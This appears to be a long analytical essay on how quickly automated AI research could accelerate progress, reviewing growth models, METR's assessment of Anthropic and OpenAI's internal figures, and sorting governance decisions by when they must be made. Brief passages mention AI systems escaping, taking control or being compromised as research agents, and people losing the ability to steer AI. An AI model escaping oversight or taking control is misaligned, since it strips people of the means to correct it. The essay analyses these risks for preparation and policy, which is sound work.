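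If AI does nine weeks of a ten-week research project 100 times as fast, those nine weeks shrink to about 15 hours. The week of work left to people still takes a week, so the project is only about nine times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up couldn't exceed tenfold. If people still had to do two weeks of the work, the limit would be fivefold.

One reply is that the human share of the work will shrink, which would raise the limit. The limit is tenfold when AI does 90% of the work, twentyfold at 95% and a hundredfold at 99%. Tadepalli also allows that plentiful work on automated tasks may partly make up for scarce work on the others. For instance, a company with unlimited AI engineers might need less of a senior researcher's judgement, because it could try several options instead of choosing one.

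In Tadepalli's model, a company moves its staff to the tasks that AI can't do. Even with unlimited AI labour, its research output can then grow by a factor of at most (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)), where h is the share of tasks that only people can do and σ measures how well research tasks substitute for one another. If σ is 0, the formula gives the same limits as Amdahl's law, so a human share of 10% allows at most a tenfold increase. At his central value of 0.61, the same share allows about a 370-fold increase. The result depends heavily on σ, and he takes his value from existing models of economic growth because there are no direct measurements for AI research.

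To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli assumes AI can do every task up to a certain length and none that take longer. He combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of the 96 tasks METR uses to measure them. On his central figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Each time the total research done to date doubles, the limit on output rises about 11-fold, and a twofold rise would be enough to keep progress from slowing.

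This suggests that human tasks won't slow AI research for long, but only if length is what makes a task hard to automate. METR's tasks have a clear beginning and end. Choosing a research agenda differs from fixing a program in more than length, and some tasks may stay difficult for AI even when its time horizon is months long. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't show that progress would be fast overall.

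Even a permanent human bottleneck might not lengthen the window much. If people always had to do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would still allow a twentyfold speed-up. People would have to keep doing at least a third of the work to hold progress below three times its earlier pace, and few would describe AI research as nearly fully automated in that case.

People might also choose to keep some tasks. Suppose a company trains each model for 12 weeks and then spends two weeks on safety tests and human approval. If better software cuts training to two weeks, each round takes four weeks instead of 14, and testing and approval go from a seventh of the schedule to half. These steps would slow progress, but the company could shorten or drop them whenever a rival seemed close.

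### Whether millions of researchers could work at once

The number of automated researchers could also grow faster than anyone's ability to use them. The standard equation leaves this out, so *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. That limit depends on what Trammell calls parallelisation technology, which includes anything that helps to divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. The amount of useful research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for coordinating them.

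If this technology improves at least as fast as the effective research workforce grows, the usual estimates of r apply. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI software in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 would no longer show that an explosion was coming, although an r below 1 would still be evidence against one.

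Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't all happen in parallel. First, training runs and experiments consist partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips. This is one reason to expect a minimum generation time. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. Today's AI systems do this badly because copies of the same model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

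Automated researchers have advantages too. They can share code and experimental records instantly, new copies don't need years of education, and copies presumably won't leave to start a rival company. Trammell thinks switching from people to machines could cause a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together productively. He also expects companies to make AI teams more varied over time, and still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

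His argument is a good reason to discount forecasts that go straight from 20 million researchers to an enormous speed-up, but how much to discount them is almost entirely unknown. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Finding the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work would provide the first direct evidence of where the limit lies.

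### Help from hardware and the wider economy

All these constraints weaken the link between better AI and faster research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how much they would have to weaken it to stop self-sustaining acceleration. The paper multiplies the strengths of the links within each feedback loop, then adds the results for all the loops. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

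Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more efficient software makes AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up research by 0.5%. Multiplying these gives the loop a strength of 0.4. Software also affects its own progress directly, because past discoveries change how hard the next ones are. If that adds 0.5, the total is 0.9, and progress slows down because the total is below 1. If AI became more useful in research, so that 1% more capable AI sped it up by 0.7%, the total would be 1.06 and progress would accelerate. A shortage of compute could later push the total back below 1 and end the acceleration.

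Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of how capable AI models are. They calculate that for this to happen, one more point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers imply that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The feedback loop therefore seems too weak to sustain acceleration at present, though it is getting stronger. They stress that both the data and the model are uncertain. Their paper isn't independent support for the other work on bottlenecks, since Whitfill, Wu and Trammell are among its authors.

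Better hardware could add to the feedback from better AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software could help engineers design better chips, which could run more automated researchers and more experiments. Higher economic output also pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if the software loop alone is not.

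In their simulation, which they fit to recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. This is an important reply to the view that a single shortage would end the acceleration, but it depends on how quickly AI takes over those tasks. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which tasks will prove hard to automate or how much they would constrain progress.

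The six years are the time until growth becomes infinite, not an estimate of the time left for decisions. Ord's floor on generation time would rule out infinite growth, and people could lose the ability to steer AI long before growth approached that point. But hardware loops are slow, so if software research stalls for lack of compute and has to wait for better chips, people would probably have years to make the main decisions, even though AI progress could still accelerate eventually.

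## What measurements inside and outside AI companies show so far

Nobody has seen fully automated AI research, but AI already does enough of the work at leading companies for outsiders to look for its effect on the pace of progress. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

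The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and internal surveys. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

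METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability. It estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

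The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR suggests the figure fell because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean part of the acceleration isn't real, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

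Much of the evidence comes from models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The newer models raised the company's previously published estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

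AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's help with research. After Mythos appeared, the writer Benjamin Todd considered rival explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* One was that Anthropic had trained a much larger model, which would bring future progress forward once but wouldn't sustain the faster pace. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which fits this explanation. Another, which Todd doubted, was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers work three times as fast.

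METR, which had the compute figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. At that 80% share, AI alone would make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps by assisting people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that this could change soon.

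METR also looked for the bottlenecks discussed in the last section. It found no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic views of compute as a bottleneck. But METR changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

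Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

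The public therefore has to rely heavily on METR's judgement. One reason to trust it is that the team hadn't expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Small differences in these numbers can matter a lot, because Anthropic's warning threshold for automated research is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

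METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has since crossed it. The plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### Why twelvefold productivity doesn't mean twelvefold progress

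Anthropic's employees describe a much larger change. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as the speed of a company.

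People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's later polls avoid at most some of these problems, since people voting quickly on Slack have little reason to think about what they would have achieved without AI.

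AI also changes what people choose to do. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to do that, so the fixes were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's normal work. In July, METR (2026) raised the possibility that AI speeds people up more than 20-fold on low-stakes code that is 5–20% as valuable as normal code. If someone writes 20 times as much code and each line is worth a tenth as much, the total value only doubles.

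Even an accurate figure of 12 would apply only to the work that AI speeds up. If AI makes half of a researcher's job 12 times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Meetings, waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next could easily make up the unchanged half.

Limited compute would reduce the effect further. Under the last section's formula, 12 times as much research labour with the same compute makes progress about 2.9 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.8, and about 1.8 times as fast if it is 0.5. So the employees could be right about their own output, and METR could also be right that the company is only about twice as fast.

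Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a useful test for claims that AI has multiplied staff productivity. If AI made staff four times as productive, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance and instead have every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thinks a gain this large is very unlikely, but would expect powerful AI much sooner if it turned out to be real.

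### What the companies have measured themselves

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, and the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

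Tests with goals fixed in advance provide better evidence. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The results allow a fair comparison between models, but the size of the gains depends on how inefficient the original code is, so they don't show that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast.

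In another test, human researchers and Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and how to score it. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

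Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 gave the better answer 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that Claude can often catch a mistake but rarely improves on good judgement.

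Anthropic doesn't think this weakness would necessarily hold AI research back for long. It argues that great ideas, such as the transformer, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Claude does this kind of work well. But Anthropic has also found that human code review has become a bottleneck now that AI writes so much code. Even if most progress comes from routine work, its pace may still depend on a small amount of checking that people can't do any faster.

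In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Researchers were running more experiments than ever before, but they also had much more compute. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

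OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed in November. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Results varied greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with two reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

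| Work given to agents | Share completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These differences matter more for the speed of research than the average does. If agents take over nearly all the monitoring but little of the environment-building, people will spend more of their time building environments, and progress will depend more on how fast they build them. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so part of the improvement since March could come from better delegation instead of better models.

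The same report included a survey of 101 research staff about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's members or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone willing to lose 40% of the team must think the remaining 60% would produce at least as much with agents as the full team would without them, which is about 1.7 times the output per person. This is a guess about a hypothetical trade, but it is closer to METR's estimate than to the Slack polls. It is also well short of the AI Futures Project's milestone for automated coding, which would mean giving up all the engineers.

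OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers on the main training run had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights. Another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. The change is small, but most people expected coming up with ideas to be the last part of research that AI would take over.

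If OpenAI's research has sped up as much as Anthropic's, its models should also be improving much faster, but the evidence for that is weaker. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% more than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year, which goes back to late 2024. The two periods overlap and the two versions of the index may not match, so the comparison doesn't refute METR's finding, but it is a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

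### Evidence from outside the companies

METR also tests public models itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour.

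The models did much worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its employees found none of the tests useful. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the difference to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, wasn't surprised by the poor results on open-ended tasks and welcomed the attempt to measure them.

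An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fits this explanation. Epoch looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found it in three, around the time companies began to train models to reason at length. Progress stayed linear on the fourth, an index based on a test called WeirdML. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't recently trained them to work that way.

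Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons are a misleading guide to real research. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that the tasks AI can handle in practice are much shorter than METR's chart or *AI 2027* suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than either would predict. In his view, benchmarks favour tidy problems because a computer must be able to score them.

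OpenAI's November figures show that its agents succeed less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR's tests suggest an even chance of success on tasks of about 27 hours. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR's tasks have checkable answers, whereas OpenAI's agents work on whatever its researchers give them. Those researchers may also assign harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, a gap this large is a strong reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week time horizon on METR's tests can do a week of a researcher's work.

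Even so, AI may be having a significant effect on research. The success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to someone who runs several at once and checks the results. METR's assessment of Anthropic found a faster pace of progress even though AI was still mainly an assistant.

### How close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself

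A company could double its pace of progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue even if the company stopped adding compute and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been adding compute and staff. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch index. The recent gain was about 9% per point.

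The Slack polls probably overstate the gain in research as a whole. If the reports behind the 9% do too, the loop is further from the threshold than it looks.

A simplified version of the model shows how a weaker loop can still speed up progress. Suppose each point on the index makes the next one 15% harder to gain, and a company adds compute and staff just fast enough to keep its pace steady. Now suppose each point also makes research 9% more productive. The next point is then only about 5.5% harder to gain, so with the same growth in compute and staff, the pace rises to about 2.6 times as many points a year and levels off. If the company then stopped adding compute and staff, its progress would slow.

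| Gain in research productivity from each index point | Eventual pace, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times |
| 7% | 2 times |
| 9% | 2.6 times |
| 12% | 5 times |
| 13.4% | 10 times |
| 15% or more | Keeps rising |

On these assumptions, a loop about halfway to the threshold would double the pace of progress, and one about nine-tenths of the way there would speed it up tenfold. Close to the threshold, small changes in the gain per point have large effects. Fivefold and tenfold speed-ups are separated by less than one and a half percentage points, and nobody can measure the gain that precisely.

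The calculation also assumes that the gain per point stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been growing, as one would expect when AI moves from suggesting code to running whole experiments. The acceleration could therefore level off at a twofold pace or continue beyond it. METR compared only two periods, before and after October 2025, and the change in pace between them fits either possibility.

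### What a twofold speed-up says about a tenfold one

By Amdahl's law, research would go twice as fast if AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed. For a tenfold speed-up, people could do at most a tenth of the original work, so AI would have to take over at least four-fifths of their half. Much of that half is choosing what to work on and judging the results, which the tests by METR and Anthropic suggest AI does worst.

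AI's share could still grow quickly, as it did at Anthropic between March and August. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as those AI already does. If companies automate the easiest work first, the predicted dates will be too early.

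Some forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated the speed-up from AI. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a twofold speed-up in October put the world several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He is judging by the pace of research at one company, while Naam, who puts AI well behind the scenario, is judging by the length of tasks that AI can complete. Both could be right if AI helps researchers more than its success rate on long tasks suggests.

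Forecasts of what would follow are even less certain. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, started from the observation that if trends continued, AI agents might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade. Chan and colleagues later extrapolated a date of mid-2028 for projects of that length. Neither date determines how much faster progress would become, which also depends on compute and on whatever work still needs people.

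The table projects overall progress using the AI Futures Project's method for forecasting automated coding, and shows how much the result depends on today's speed-up. It assumes that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding, though overall progress might well accelerate more slowly.

| Speed-up in October 2026 | Basis for the figure | Time until a tenfold speed-up |
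|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 32 months |
| 1.4 times | METR's figure with other companies' models included | 22 months |
| 1.9 times | METR's main benchmark estimate | 17 months |
| 2.9 times | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 11 months |

Under the main estimate, Anthropic's progress would become ten times as fast in early 2028. The 12 months for which METR looked for bottlenecks end before then, so even if Anthropic meets none in that period, it could still meet one before reaching that speed.

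## Which decisions would fall inside the window

If AI progress became ten times as fast in 2028 or soon after, companies and governments would face at least eight large decisions. Companies would have to decide whether to let AI systems run research with little human review, whether to slow down, whom to tell about what their systems can do, and how to protect those systems from theft. Governments would have to decide what role to take in AI development and whether to bargain with rival countries. Someone would also have to decide what values and loyalties the most capable systems should have, and how people should share the wealth and new resources that follow.

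People have to make a decision inside the window only if they can't settle it earlier and can't safely leave it until later. It would be surprising if all eight decisions met both conditions.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. This would include progress in medicine, weapons, energy and other technologies as well as AI.

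MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on how fast research effort grows. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. In March 2025, they estimated that the computing power available to run AI was growing 2.5-fold a year and that AI was becoming ten times as efficient to run each year, which together would enlarge an AI workforce 25-fold a year. This makes little difference while AI does a small share of the world's research, but once AI matches the human total, its growth determines how fast overall research effort grows. Allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort. In their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI doesn't accelerate its own development, the increase is still ten-million-fold.

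The calculation behind this apparently enormous margin treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for laboratory work by raising the required increase to about 10,000-fold, but that figure is a guess. If thought and experiments complement each other strongly enough, no amount of extra thought alone would suffice. They reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics stalled. Their estimate of average progress may therefore still be right, but the decisions governments face would depend on whether the progress came in mathematics or in weapons.

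They illustrate such a decade by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and the others would have taken a different and much riskier course.

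People would not also think and meet ten times as fast, so history would not simply finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second comparison, in which technology advances as it did over the real century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling greatly affects the quality of present and future lives. Their list includes AI systems taking control, new weapons of mass destruction, people using AI to seize power, regimes that make themselves permanent, the moral status of AI systems, the ownership of resources in space and damage to public reasoning. Some are opportunities, such as the chance to share very great wealth. They also expect challenges that nobody has thought of yet, since even a careful forecaster in 1925 would have missed much of what followed.

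But a decade is much longer than the 6 to 18 months that Cotra suggested for the window. Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about everything on their list, many of the decisions could still come years apart.

### When a problem can be left for later

Some people who expect superintelligence think the only problem that needs attention now is making sure AI systems have the right goals. They argue that systems with the right goals can solve the remaining problems, and that nothing else will matter if we fail to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree, since searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value if AI will soon do it far better. But they also describe several situations in which waiting would be a mistake.

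A problem may arise before AI can help with it. For example, someone might use moderately capable AI to take over a country. Wiser systems developed later couldn't restore the balance of power, because the new rulers would control them.

The chance to act may also disappear before the problem arrives. Officials and company leaders usually serve for years, so if the window opens halfway through a president's term, voters have already chosen who will make the government's decisions. AI researchers can refuse to work for a reckless company, but they lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. New institutions and treaties can take years to set up, and people need time to learn enough to use them well.

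Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.) The United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, since 100 is two tenfold steps above 1 and two below 10,000. Sharing the total would give each country about 5,000 units, 50 times that guaranteed amount.

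The same method shows when the chance to agree would disappear. A country with a 90% chance of winning would value the gamble at about 4,000 units, so it should still accept an even split. At 95%, the gamble is worth about 6,300 units, so it should refuse. The cut-off is about 92%. The example assumes that governments value resources this way and agree about the odds. It also requires some way to hold the eventual winner to its promise, which the essay regards as uncertain. But it shows why this decision might have to be made early, before the resources exist.

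Finally, early work can improve the help people later get from AI. Better data could make AI useful for a particular problem a few months sooner, which could matter a great deal in such a fast period.

By these standards, MacAskill and Moorhouse think most preparation for advanced nanotechnology, or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, can wait. They would like only a few people to become experts in these areas now.

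People can safely leave a problem until after the window only if AI then has acceptable goals and does not serve a small group at everyone else's expense. By then AI will be too capable for people to steer, so any decision that affects whether those conditions hold has to be made before the window closes.

### Software effects and physical effects

How soon a decision is due also depends on whether the change that prompts it is digital or physical. An AI system that finds a way into a rival's network can use it the same day, but new drones need factories, new medicines need trials, and most other products need time to spread.

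MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industry to accelerate eventually. If robots could do nearly all physical work, factories could build more robots and factories without waiting for human workers, and output might double every few years or even every few months. But they say today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. People would have to help build the first good ones, so the acceleration would start fairly gradually.

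In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra guessed that robots that can run the whole supply chain for making more AI might arrive a year or a couple of years after AI beats the best experts at all work people can do remotely. If the window lasts a year, AI could transform hacking, persuasion and military planning within it, while most of the industrial growth would come at its end or afterwards.

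Decisions about how to divide that growth can therefore wait longer than decisions about who controls the software, and so can most decisions about space. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for acting early on space because countries may reach major new agreements by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years. Early diplomacy is reasonable, but a treaty that has lasted for decades among countries of comparable strength might not restrain a country that had become far stronger than all the others. Decisions about who gets that strength therefore still seem more urgent.

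Physical delays don't always give people more time to decide. If a defence takes two years to build, people have to decide to build it well before a fast-moving threat appears.

### Sorting the eight decisions

Most of the eight decisions have parts that fall at different times. The table sorts these parts using the tests above.

| Decision | What people could settle beforehand | What would fall inside the window | What could wait |
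|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI run research with little review | The tests a system must pass and who signs off | Whether a particular system has really passed | Very little |
| Slowing down | The conditions for a slowdown and ways to verify it | Whether those conditions hold | When and how to speed up again |
| Whom to tell | Who gets reports, and how soon | What to do about a finding that no rule foresaw | A full public history |
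| Securing the models | Nearly all of it | The response to a theft or an escape | Very little |
| The state's role | Legal powers, trained staff and limits on both | Whether to use the powers | Permanent arrangements for ownership |
| Bargaining with rivals | Basic terms and means of inspection | The response to a suspected breach | Shares of resources that nobody can reach yet |
| Values and loyalties of AI systems | Whose orders a system must refuse | Whether training has worked | Many deeper moral questions |
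| Sharing gains and new resources | Broad principles and a ban on grabbing them first | Emergency help for people who lose their income | Most of the details |

Security is the clearest case of a decision that is already due. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents have insider access to companies' most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence how the company builds its future systems. If the company waited for full automation before dealing with this risk, its next generation of systems might already be compromised.

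Companies can also decide much about AI systems' values and loyalties in advance, because they already write documents that describe how their systems should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. People can debate what that system should do if the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses, without waiting for superhuman AI. But they can't find out whether a system has learned the answer until that system exists.

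The right time to decide on the legal rights of AI systems is less clear. Nobody knows which systems, if any, are conscious, and a rule such as one vote per copy would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest, so there is good reason not to rush legislation. MacAskill and Moorhouse still want people to study the options now, because companies may create enormous numbers of these systems before researchers agree on whether they are conscious, and early habits may be hard to change.

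The claim that all the major decisions must fall inside the window is wrong, or at least much too strong. The decisions that can't be moved outside it are mostly judgements about particular systems and events, such as whether a test result is reassuring, whether a rival has cheated, or whether the moment for a slowdown has come. These may be the most important decisions. In *AI 2027*, the outcome depends on whether a committee believes the evidence against a single AI system.

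Any preparation that people neglect beforehand would also have to be done inside the window. If a government has already agreed on the conditions for a slowdown, it only has to judge whether the evidence meets them when it arrives. Without that agreement, it must also decide what a slowdown is, who has the authority to order it and how to check that companies comply.

Even people who doubt that the window will be short have this reason to prepare. Toby Ord is one of them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says an intelligence explosion is credible but probably won't happen. He still wants a moratorium on superintelligence, a US–China deal that each side can verify, and moral norms against the most reckless research. He also wants people to divide their efforts between plans that would work if AGI came next year and plans that would work if it came after 2040.

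### Early choices that settle later ones

Early decisions may close off later ones, a possibility that sorting decisions by date ignores. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a temporary advantage could become permanent. Leaders of a world government who were confident of staying in power for 10 years could use that time to develop the means of staying for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive choice would be the one that gave them the first 10 years, even though nobody would yet have the means to rule forever.

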